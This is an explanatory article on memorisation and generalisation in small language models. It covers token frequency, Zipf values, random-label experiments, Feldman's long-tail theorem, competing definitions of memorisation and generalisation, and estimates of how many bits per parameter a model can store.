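# Memorisation and generalisation in small language models, and what sensitivity to token frequency shows

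## Small language models, tokens and token frequency

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers use a large body of writing, the training corpus, to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The trained model can often complete a sentence grammatically or answer a question. It may do this by reproducing something in the corpus, which researchers call memorisation, or by using a procedure learned in training that also works on cases outside the corpus, which they call generalisation. Both terms have competing definitions, and one model can both memorise and generalise, perhaps within a single answer.

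A model that completes "24 times 18 is" with "432" may be repeating a multiplication table from a web page, or it may be multiplying, and the output alone doesn't show which.

### Next-token and masked prediction

Before training starts, a program called a tokeniser splits the corpus into tokens, the units that a model takes in and predicts. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that appears often in research on memorisation, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*.

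During training, the model receives the opening of a passage, such as "24 times 18 is", and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up which token came next and computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the passage continues with "432" and the tokeniser treats 432 as one token. With p = 0.01 the loss is about 4.6 (in natural logarithms), and with p = 0.5 it is about 0.7. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats the process with more text. GPT-J's developers trained it this way on 402 billion tokens.

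Training does not specifically reward multiplication. The loss on this passage falls equally far whether the parameters store the string or carry out the calculation, so a low loss does not show which has happened. Training does not optimise for truth either. Hugging Face warns that the most likely next token is often not the accurate one. For example, text that begins "24 times 18 is" could continue "hard to do in your head". Researchers therefore tend to give a model the calculation as a question, often after a few solved examples. To test grammar, they do not need a question. They can multiply the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of a whole sentence, then compare that figure for a correct sentence and an incorrect one.

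GPT-J is a language model in the textbook sense of *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) because it predicts each token from the context on its left. Google's BERT uses the context on both sides. A model that did this with the full text would see the word it had to predict, so Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid some of the words. Their program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It puts a blank marker at 80% of those positions and a random token at 10%, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position. The program doesn't always use the blank marker because the marker never appears in the text that people later feed to the model. Given "24 times ___ is 432", BERT can use the 432 as evidence for the 18.

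BERT differs from GPT-J in two ways that matter for research on frequency. Multiplying BERT's outputs does not give a sentence probability as directly as it does for GPT-J. BERT also has to predict only about one in seven occurrences of a word on any one pass through the corpus, so one appearance of "24" does not give it the same training as it gives GPT-J.

### What counts as small

There is no agreed boundary between small and large language models. "Small" usually means between a few million and a few billion parameters, though its meaning has shifted over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 models in stages, partly out of concern over misuse, and the one it held back longest has 1.56 billion parameters. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. The largest model that an Abu Dhabi institute released in September 2026 has 375 billion, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases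 fully open-source models with training data, code*.

Much of the work on memorisation in small models uses a few model families. EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo* describes a series that the research group built as a first attempt at models like GPT-3. EleutherAI also made Pythia, a set of models for research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) give eight sizes in *Pythia*, and *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) also covers two smaller ones. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo series. The OLMo sizes below come from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), *Olmo 3* (2025) and, for the newest and smallest models, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026).

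| Family | Prediction | Parameters | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked | 110M, 340M | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | next token | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.56B | OpenAI's own web text, not released |
| GPT-Neo and GPT-J | next token | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B; GPT-J 6B | the Pile, released |
| Pythia | next token | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | the Pile, released, in a fixed order |
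| OLMo | next token | OLMo 2: 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B; Olmo 3: 7B, 32B; Olmicro: 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | released |

The upper ends of Pythia and OLMo are not small by any ordinary standard, so a finding about "Pythia" means little without the size.

The total parameter count can also be misleading for the smallest models. Every model needs a table that turns each token into a row of numbers, and Pythia has a second table that turns numbers back into tokens. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, only 18.9 million parameters lie outside these tables, so the tables hold nearly three quarters of the parameters. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the parameters outside the tables for most purposes.

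The most obvious reason to study small models is that they take less computing to train. Ai2 reports that pretraining the 275-million-parameter Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, while the 2.7-billion-parameter version takes about a week on sixteen such machines, over a hundred times as much machine time. Researchers can therefore train a small model several times, changing only one thing between runs. A Stanford team trained GPT-2 small (124M) and medium (355M) on a public corpus five times each, from different random starting points, so that others can check whether a result is due to chance in a single run.

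Biderman and colleagues took partly trained Pythia models of 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, from a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, and finished training them on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. At every size, the models then made fewer stereotyped choices on a test that links pronouns to occupations. Because everything else stayed fixed, the difference comes from the pronouns, which a comparison of two unrelated corpora could not have shown. Researchers can train many more networks when they are smaller still, though these are not language models. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand on one toy task about strings of ones and zeros, with nine for each combination of settings.

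The other reason is that some small models have public training corpora. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could count how often "24" occurred in the training text of GPT-Neo (1.3B and 2.7B) and GPT-J (6B) because EleutherAI had released the Pile. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-3. Known training data was also a reason to choose OLMo models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokeniser, but the standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion, so a count over the whole Pile includes text they never received. Because Pythia's training data has a fixed order and each model has 154 saved stages, researchers can restrict a count to the text a given model had received by a given point in training.

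A drawback of small models is that they fail at many tasks. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models below 1 billion parameters do badly at arithmetic even late in training. When nearly all the answers are wrong, we can learn little from comparing common numbers with rare ones.

### Word frequency and the Zipf scale

A few words, such as "the" and "of", make up a large share of any English text, while most of the words in a dictionary hardly ever occur. Plain counts are awkward over such a wide range, so researchers often use the Zipf scale, a logarithmic scale named after the linguist George Zipf. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so one point is a tenfold difference in frequency. A word at Zipf 3 occurs about once per million words, and "the", at roughly one word in twenty, has a Zipf value near 7.7.

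In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) use the scale to build test sentences in three bands. The common band runs from 3.5 to 5.5, or about 3 to 300 occurrences per million words, and contains words like "daughter". The rare band runs from 2.4 to 3.2 and contains "widower". The rarest band runs from 1.2 to 2.2, or 16 to 160 occurrences per billion words, and contains "songster" and "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun).

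However, a word that is rare in English can still occur many times in a model's training data. If a word at Zipf 2 were as common in BERT's corpus as in English generally, it would occur about 330 times in the corpus's 3.3 billion words. In the 300 billion tokens used to train a Pythia model, it would occur tens of thousands of times, or nearly so. Even the least frequent numbers in Razeghi and colleagues' range occur millions of times in the Pile. A study of "frequent" and "rare" items may therefore be comparing extremely common items with very common ones, and may include nothing new to the model. Zipf values also usually come from general collections of text, as White and Arase's did, so they only approximate word frequencies in a particular model's training data.

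The way language models are trained is a reason to expect token frequency to matter. A model turns tokens into numbers using a table with one row per token. Training adjusts each row almost entirely on passages that contain its token, so a rare token's row is adjusted less often.

### Four counts that go by one name

"Frequency" can mean at least four different quantities, and for "24 times 18 is 432" they can differ by many orders of magnitude.

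The narrowest measure of frequency is the count of a single token, meaning one entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary, regardless of the text around it. This is token frequency in the strict sense, but few of the studies cited on the subject measure it, and most count words instead. Razeghi and colleagues split the Pile at white space and counted whole numbers of fewer than seven digits. This method misses the 24 in "24/7", although a model's tokeniser may well produce a separate token for it. White and Arase count each exact word form, so "walks" and "walked" have separate frequencies. Researchers commonly use such counts in place of token frequency, which is probably harmless for a short number like 24.

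Word frequency is a less reliable guide to token frequency when words are rare. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary by joining character sequences that often occur together, so a frequent word tends to get its own token, while a rare word tends to be split into several. "Songster", for example, might become "song" and "ster", which both occur in plenty of other words, so the word is rare but its tokens are not. If a model handles "songster" well, that is therefore not evidence that it can handle rare tokens, and if it handles the word badly, the cause may be the splitting rather than the rarity.

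Co-occurrence frequency is the number of times that two or more terms appear near each other. For a problem such as 24 × 18, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often 24 and 18 occur within five words of each other, and separately how often 24 occurs that close to the answer, 432. Their counts ignore order and meaning, so "18 of the 24 players" counts just as "24 times 18" does. Studies define "near" differently. For trivia questions, Biderman and colleagues counted a hit when all the important names in a question and its answer occurred anywhere in the same training sequence, which for Pythia is 2,048 tokens long.

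The last level is the whole passage, word for word. The usual test for verbatim memorisation works at this level. Biderman and colleagues gave a model 32 tokens from its training text and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. That test would catch "24 times 18 is 432" only inside something longer, such as a printed table. GPT-3's developers instead searched for short exact phrases, such as two numbers joined by a plus sign and followed by an equals sign. They found few and, as Razeghi and colleagues recount, took this as a sign that the model's arithmetic was probably not memorised. Looser combinations could still have helped the model, even if exact phrases were rare.

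Each occurrence of the full sentence in the corpus also adds to the counts for 24 with 18 and for 24 alone, but a corpus can contain 24 many millions of times without ever containing the product of 24 and 18.

Researchers studying small models therefore have two questions to answer. The first is how much of a model's success at multiplying 24 by 18, or at making a verb agree with its subject, comes from stored text and how much comes from a procedure that would work on new cases. The second is what we can infer about the source of the answer if accuracy rises with the frequency of 24 alone, or if it stays level from the rarest numbers to the most common.

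## The debate over neural networks and the definitions it turns on

Most of the early evidence on memorisation in neural networks comes from image classifiers, not language models. An image classifier receives a picture and outputs a label, such as "frog". Its training error is the share of training pictures it labels wrongly, and its test error is the share it labels wrongly among pictures outside the training set. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

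Classical learning theory connects this gap to the variety of functions a model can represent. Suppose we fit a curve to ten noisy points. A straight line misses most of them by a little, but it gives sensible values in between. A ninth-degree polynomial goes through all ten and may swing wildly between them. It would have gone through any other ten points too, so its perfect fit is no evidence of where an eleventh would fall. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that, on this view, we should not expect a model that can memorise arbitrary data to generalise.

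One standard measure of this flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Give each of n training examples a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and look for the function h in the model's repertoire that matches those labels best:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

E is the average over many random labellings. If the functions output +1 or −1, R is 1 when the model can match every random labelling and close to 0 when it can barely beat chance. The theory's upper limit on the generalisation gap rises with R, so a value near 0 guarantees a small gap, but at 1 the limit is too high to rule out a gap of any size.

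### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran almost exactly this test on networks that people were using. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR10, which has ten classes, a random label and trained as usual. A small Inception network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all the random labels, but scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures, but it scored 85.75% on new ones. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes.

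R is therefore close to its maximum for these networks. Both CIFAR10 runs used the same architecture, number of parameters and training program, so no measure that depends only on those can explain why one run ended at 86% and the other at 10%.

The usual defence was regularisation, meaning any addition to training that discourages complicated solutions, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Regularisation helped a little, as Small Inception scored 89% on new pictures with weight decay and randomly cropped training pictures, and 86% with neither. But it did not prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with two regularisers.

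Zhang and colleagues also proved that the capacity to memorise is cheap. For any n distinct data points of d numbers each, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights produces any labels we like. The construction is short:

- The first d weights project the points onto a line, where they fall in some order.
- Another n weights set thresholds, one just before each point. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to its threshold and a rising value after it, so the first point activates one unit, the second point two, and so on.
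- The last n weights give the labels. The first weight gets point one right, the second corrects point two without disturbing point one, and the process continues down the line.

For CIFAR10 this comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in small Inception. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the evidence that ordinary training can find a perfect fit comes from the random-label runs.

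These results show that a model able to memorise all its training data can still generalise well. The classical bounds still hold, but they are too loose to be useful here. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the combination as a puzzle, because the learning algorithm generalises well without a simple class of models to choose from. The results also leave open what a network does with real data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. It had learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the exceptions as well.

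### Simple patterns first

A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels might simply store true labels too. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, then checked whether networks trained on real data behave differently.

Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real pictures, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the pictures with random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty by no more than chance would produce. Examples stored one at a time should all be equally difficult, so the easy pictures must have been easy because they shared patterns with the rest.

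Another experiment trained a network on a mix of true and random labels. Its accuracy on clean test pictures peaked before it had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Enlarging the training set also lengthened training much more for noisy data than for real data. This is what one would expect if the network had to store each new noisy example separately, while each new real example mostly repeated familiar patterns. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, sharply reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

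Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks use patterns before they store examples by brute force. The evidence for that order is good, at least in the small networks they trained. Their definition of memorisation is weaker, because networks trained on noise do more than store it. When real pictures were given random labels, the examples varied in difficulty by more than chance, which they took as a sign of some shared patterns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network on random labels first can help it learn from new pictures afterwards, though under some conditions it hurts.

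The order also depends on the amount of data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise. The number of training steps before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of strings. With 4,096 strings or more, the models' error rate under the grammar's rules fell below 15% before they started to memorise, but with 1,024 strings, they started to memorise before they had learned the deepest rules. In grokking, the order is reversed, and accuracy on unseen cases jumps long after the network has fitted its training cases.

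### Long-tailed data

In both of these studies memorisation is at best harmless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that high accuracy can require it.

His starting point is that real datasets have a long tail of rare subgroups. A collection of bird photographs may include just one heron seen from behind. A learner cannot determine from that one photograph whether rear-view herons are common enough to appear in the test. If it ignores all such one-off examples, it loses accuracy on the subgroups that do appear again. To avoid this loss, it has to store the one-off examples, including many that will never be useful.

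Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring them. In the basic version there are N separate points, each standing for a subgroup. The learner has no advance information about which points are common, and it receives n examples. Let α be the frequency of a point, drawn from the overall spread of frequencies. The expected frequency of a point that has appeared exactly ℓ times is

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1−α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1−α)^(n−ℓ)]

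The denominator reflects how likely points are to appear ℓ times, and the numerator weights each possibility by the frequency itself. The theorem is then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of points seen ℓ times that the learner gets wrong)

A point that the learner gets wrong adds its own frequency to the test error. Nobody can observe that frequency directly, but its expected value after ℓ appearances is τ_ℓ, so not fitting the point adds τ_ℓ to the expected test error.

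How much this matters depends on how many points in the tail of the distribution have frequencies around 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 points and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. With ten equally common classes, Feldman estimates that not fitting them adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%. If hardly any points had frequencies around 1/n, the increase would be negligible.

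The theorem shows that a learner should fit its one-off examples, but it can sometimes do this without memorising them. A learner that can multiply gets "24 times 18" right without storing the answer. It must store the answer when the other examples don't determine it, as with the capital of a small country or the past tense of "go". So for language models, the argument applies much more strongly to facts and exceptions than to arithmetic.

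Feldman argues that Arpit and colleagues' dropout result is not a counterexample, even though dropout reduced memorisation of noise with almost no loss of test accuracy. Nearly all their regularised networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly but scored at most 78% on new pictures, so he concludes that they must have memorised many true labels. Only two regularisers prevented the network from fitting the true labels almost perfectly, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit noise.

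Other evidence fits the theory. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence a model. Feldman cites a case in which it cut accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. In later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, he found that removing memorised examples from the training set lowered test accuracy significantly. However, much of what a network stores is useless. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, notes that a network probably memorises every example in the tail, but only some of them affect its answer on any test case. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds it unclear how closely the settings in such proofs resemble typical datasets.

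### What counts as memorisation

Zhang, Arpit and Feldman wrote about memorised labels, but language models output text. Researchers have defined memorisation for these models in several ways, and the same answer can count as memorised under one definition but not another.

The most familiar definition is verbatim memorisation, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) lists as a prominent one. It is easy to check whether a model continues a training passage word for word, but the criterion is very narrow, since a single changed comma fails it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe two attempts to loosen it. One treats memory as a mosaic, in which a model can assemble a passage from training texts that only partly overlap with it. The other counts a passage as memorised if some prompt much shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. This second definition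 works for a page of a novel but not for "24 times 18 is 432", which is so short that there is hardly room for a much shorter prompt.

Counterfactual memorisation depends on what would have happened without the example. Feldman's formula is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S gives yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without example i gives yᵢ for xᵢ]

Here A is the training procedure, S the dataset, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) one example with its label. The probabilities are over the randomness in training. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time with the example in training and 10% of the time without it, the score is 0.85. If leaving the example out only lowers accuracy to 93%, the score is 0.02, and the model must have learned the answer from other examples. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

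Averaged over a dataset, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on unseen examples, so the average score is the expected generalisation gap. Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network fitted both true and random labels perfectly, but by this calculation its average score was about 0.14 with true labels and about 0.90 with random ones.

Retraining a language model once for every passage in its corpus is impractical, so *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses random subsets instead. As *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure, the researchers trained 400 models on different subsets of the data, then compared the models whose subset included a given text with those whose subset did not. The texts that scored high on this comparison were mostly unusual, such as passages in capitals,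 tables, bullet lists and multilingual pages. All the models were far smaller than GPT-3. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) replaces the probability of a correct label in the formula with any measure of accuracy on an example, which suits text better.

Counterfactual scores are designed to exclude common knowledge. If a proverb appears on a thousand web pages, removing one page from the training data has almost no effect on the model, because 999 copies remain. A model may therefore reproduce the proverb perfectly, a clear case of verbatim memorisation, even though every page that contains it has a counterfactual score near zero.

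The remaining definition applies to the whole model. It counts the bits of information that the model holds about its particular dataset beyond the general patterns found in all data of that kind. If the training corpus were compressed once with the help of the trained model and once with the help of an ideal model that contains only the general patterns, the amount memorised would be the number of bits the trained model saves compared with the ideal one. A model can memorise a great deal in this sense without ever reproducing a passage. Researchers have used this idea to measure the storage capacity of small models.

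### What counts as generalisation

Definitions of generalisation vary even more. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments on language systems and found no agreement on what good generalisation is. Their taxonomy classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and the stage of training at which it arises. The six types are generalisation to new combinations, to new grammatical forms, across tasks, across languages and across domains, and robustness, which means not relying on accidental regularities in the training data.

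In its loosest sense, generalisation means accuracy on held-out data. Researchers split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This was the standard method for decades, but Hupkes and colleagues collect many cases in which systems with excellent held-out scores failed when the test changed. A random split gives the test data the same mix of common and rare cases as the training data, so common cases dominate the score. A model that multiplies common numbers well and rare numbers badly can still score very well.

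A stricter test changes the distribution. Hupkes and colleagues write the probability of an input x with output y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). They call it covariate shift when p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. A multiplication test that uses only rare numbers is an example, because it changes how often each question appears but not its correct answer.

Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as systematically recombining elements learned earlier to produce the correct output for a new input made from them. They knew of few attempts to test it in pure language models, where inputs and outputs are both just text, and they left open how to do so.

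In the strictest sense, generalisation means applying a rule regardless of content. Someone who knows the rule for multiplication can apply it to any two numbers, familiar or not. None of the six types quite captures this. The closest are tests of whether a model handles new words in known grammatical structures, along with what Hupkes and colleagues call the intrinsic motivation for testing, which is to find out whether a model learned the task in the intended way. Yet much of the argument over frequency relies on this strict sense. Hupkes and colleagues cite Razeghi and colleagues' work on number frequencies as a case of models relying on memorisation rather than generalisation. That reading makes sense if a general ability has to work equally well on all numbers, but generalisation measured by held-out accuracy does not require this.

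Newer definitions have not settled the debate. *Learned or Memorized?* defines generalisation as finding underlying patterns in the training data and using them to produce new outputs. A model would meet that definition whether it estimated 24 × 18 from stored products of nearby numbers or carried out long multiplication.

### One product, seven verdicts

Take a model whose training corpus never contained the question "24 times 18" with its answer. The model answers 432. On other products that it never met in training, it is right 90% of the time when the numbers are common and 60% of the time when they are rare. (The figures are invented.)

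| Definition | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Not memorised, as there is no passage to reproduce | A search finds the sum in another notation, such as "24*18=432", and the model completes that passage |
| Counterfactual memorisation | No score, as the product is not in the dataset | Nothing for this item, but related items such as "18 times 24 is 432" do have scores |
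| Information beyond general patterns | No verdict from one answer | An estimate of the bits stored by the whole model |
| Held-out accuracy | Generalises, if a random held-out sample gives similar results | Accuracy on products from training turns out to be far higher than on held-out ones |
| Shifted distribution | Generalises in part | Accuracy on rare numbers proves no better than guessing, or matches accuracy on common ones |
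| New combinations of known parts | Generalises for 24 and 18, undecided for rare numbers | The model handles each rare number well in other tasks but cannot multiply them |
| Rule regardless of content | Does not generalise, judging by accuracy alone | The errors turn out to come from misreading the numbers, with correct multiplication afterwards |

The counterfactual row needs the most care, because an answer can depend on both a stored fact and a general rule. Suppose researchers remove every copy of "18 times 24 is 432", retrain the model, and see its accuracy on "24 times 18" drop from 90% to 20%. The model relied on the stored fact, but that fact had the numbers in the other order, so the model also needed the general rule that order does not matter in multiplication. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* has a separate measure for this, counterfactual influence, which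 is how much a training example changes a model's output on a different text.

How to judge a model's performance on new combinations depends on what counts as a part. If the tokeniser keeps 24 as one token, the whole number is a part, and the model may have barely learned the parts that are rare. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, even the rarest number consists of very common parts, so unfamiliar parts are less likely to explain a drop in accuracy on rare numbers. The model may also work out 24 × 18 by adding two stored products, 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 8 = 192, in which case it has memorised the parts and generalised to the whole.

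A person who makes more mistakes with unfamiliar numbers would also fail the strictest definition if we looked only at accuracy. We would learn more from the pattern of errors. For example, an answer of 408 to 24 × 18 would be consistent with a model that multiplies correctly but has mistaken 18 for 17, since 24 × 17 is 408.

### Whether memorisation excludes generalisation

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that the capacity to memorise does not prevent generalisation. A model might still lose its general procedure once it actually memorises, or this might happen in language models but not in image classifiers. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with addition in *Reason to Rote*.

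They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-J and Pythia, on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. It had four layers and, if those have the usual proportions, roughly 3 million parameters. In 5% of the training sums, they replaced the answer with one in which every digit was wrong. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the model had to learn 7143 instead of 5485. Adding the two numbers doesn't give 7143, so the model could only produce that answer by memorising it. By the end of training, the model gave nearly all the wrong answers it had been trained on, and it also answered nearly all of 10,000 new sums correctly.

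About 4,000 steps into training, the model answered almost all the corrupted sums correctly, although it had never received the correct answers to them. It began to give the wrong answers from its training data only after about step 5,000. Even then, Du and colleagues could often recover the correct sum from the model's middle layers. The model therefore kept the general procedure after memorising the wrong answers, even for the sums it got wrong. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results, though Du and colleagues accept that generalisation would collapse if enough of the answers were wrong.

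Memorisation can also help generalisation. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) analysed a linear model in which each example is a sum of a few features, some common and some very rare. They proved that the model can learn many rare features from a single appearance of each and then handle combinations of them that never occurred in training. This works because most examples contain at most one rare feature, so its contribution can be worked out from one example once the contributions of the common features are known.

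Zhou and colleagues then trained image networks to add up the values of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that appeared once each, with values from 0 to 9. Each test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. A network that processed the pictures separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it was allowed to memorise its training data. When the researchers used strong weight decay to discourage memorisation, the loss rose to 2.87. A network that mixed the three pictures together from its first layer had a loss of about 23 either way.

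This is good evidence that stored examples can support correct answers to new questions, but the successful network had a large advantage because addition was built into it and it only had to learn the values. Two other versions, which had to learn how to combine the pictures, also did better with memorisation (0.17 against 1.55, and 0.14 against 0.64), so built-in addition isn't the whole explanation. Weight decay is also an imprecise way to limit memorisation, since it restricts everything a network learns, not just its memory for rare pictures. Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can hurt composition when rare examples have wrong labels or misleading associations.

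*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) provides some direct evidence from language models. Researchers first trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to memorise facts, using a special token in place of a normal question. They then trained it on 50 of the facts for each relation, using one ordinary wording. The model could retrieve the other 50 too, even with new wordings, though it did less well on those when it had to write out the answer. Better memorisation in the first stage led to better generalisation in the second.

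Memorisation and generalisation exclude each other in one sense, which follows from Feldman's formula. If a model always gets a training example right, its counterfactual score for that example is 1 minus the accuracy it would have had on the example without training on it. A higher score therefore means less generalisation to that example. Verbatim memorisation does not exclude generalisation in this way. A model may recite "24 times 18 is 432" from a table in its corpus and also be able to work it out, in which case deleting the table would not change its answer.

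*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that critics cite better performance on frequent items as a sign that language models do not truly reason or generalise. This frequency effect counts against a model that is supposed to apply a rule regardless of content. However, a model can show the effect and still have high held-out accuracy. A model that recombines known parts can also show it if it knows some parts better than others.

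## How much a small model can store, and which text it stores

One argument that small language models generalise is that they are too small to memorise much of their training text. A model of 100 million parameters fits in about 200 megabytes, while its training corpus may run to hundreds of gigabytes, so most of what it gets right would have to come from general patterns. We can check this argument against measurements of how many bits of information a parameter can hold.

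### Capacity measured on random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the last definition of memorisation in the previous section. They distinguish unintended memorisation, which is a model's information about its particular dataset, from generalisation, which is its information about the process that produces such data, such as grammar or arithmetic. They don't accept a model's correct answer for 2¹⁰⁰ as proof of memorisation, even if a training passage contains the question and its 31-digit answer.

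In their calculation, a reference model stands in for the general patterns. Since a model that gives a passage x the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, the number of bits memorised is

m(x) = log₂ max{p_trained(x), p_reference(x)} − log₂ p_reference(x)

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage. If the trained model needs 150, it has memorised 50 bits of the passage, and if it needs 210, it has memorised none.

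To measure the most a model can hold, Morris and colleagues used random data, which leaves nothing to generalise. They trained models with the GPT-2 design, from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and there are no patterns that would let a model store it in fewer. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

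Storing the parameters at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision is not used to store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also come from training with extreme repetition. Training ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model trained on 36,000 sequences saw each one more than 50,000 times.

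The evidence for larger models is less direct, because it doesn't measure bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used their results to predict how well one could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training set. For a 124-million-parameter model, they chose three dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The observed scores were 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. The predictions for a 1.56-billion-parameter model were closer, off by at most about four points. These results support the general relationship between capacity and dataset size.

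### When the data exceed capacity

The same team then trained models on web text, cut into 64-token passages with duplicates removed. As the training set grew towards a model's capacity, loss on unseen text rose. It began to fall only when the data exceeded capacity, at around 100,000 passages. Memorisation, measured against a stronger reference model, rose at first and then fell as the models learned reusable patterns. One possible explanation, which Morris and colleagues mention, is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them.

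This is the best evidence for the argument from size, since ordinary training corpora are far larger than 100,000 short passages. But limited capacity isn't the only thing that can make a model generalise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with roughly five thousand to tens of millions of parameters, on division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Each model was trained on half of the possible questions. With the prime 113, the answers in that half come to about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to store all of those answers.

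If models generalised only when they ran out of room, those somewhat above the required size should have memorised first. They didn't. Their accuracy on unseen questions rose without any delay behind their accuracy on the training questions. Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. They timed memorisation separately, on random answers, and found that it took about

12.07 × e^(11.1 f) passes through the data

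where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.5 this is about 3,100 passes, and at f = 0.1 it is about 37. A model with only moderate room to spare memorises slowly, so the general solution arrives first. A much larger model memorises quickly and generalises later, which is grokking.

The result comes from a task with one compact rule, whereas language has many exceptions that no rule covers. It still weakens the case for linking capacity to generalisation, as does the addition model from the previous section. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model's roughly 3 million parameters could have stored its 40,000 training sums many times over, yet it learned to add. Song and Ye adapted Morris and colleagues' method but got a capacity figure less than a quarter as large, so we shouldn't assume that 3.6 applies in general.

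### Capacity for facts

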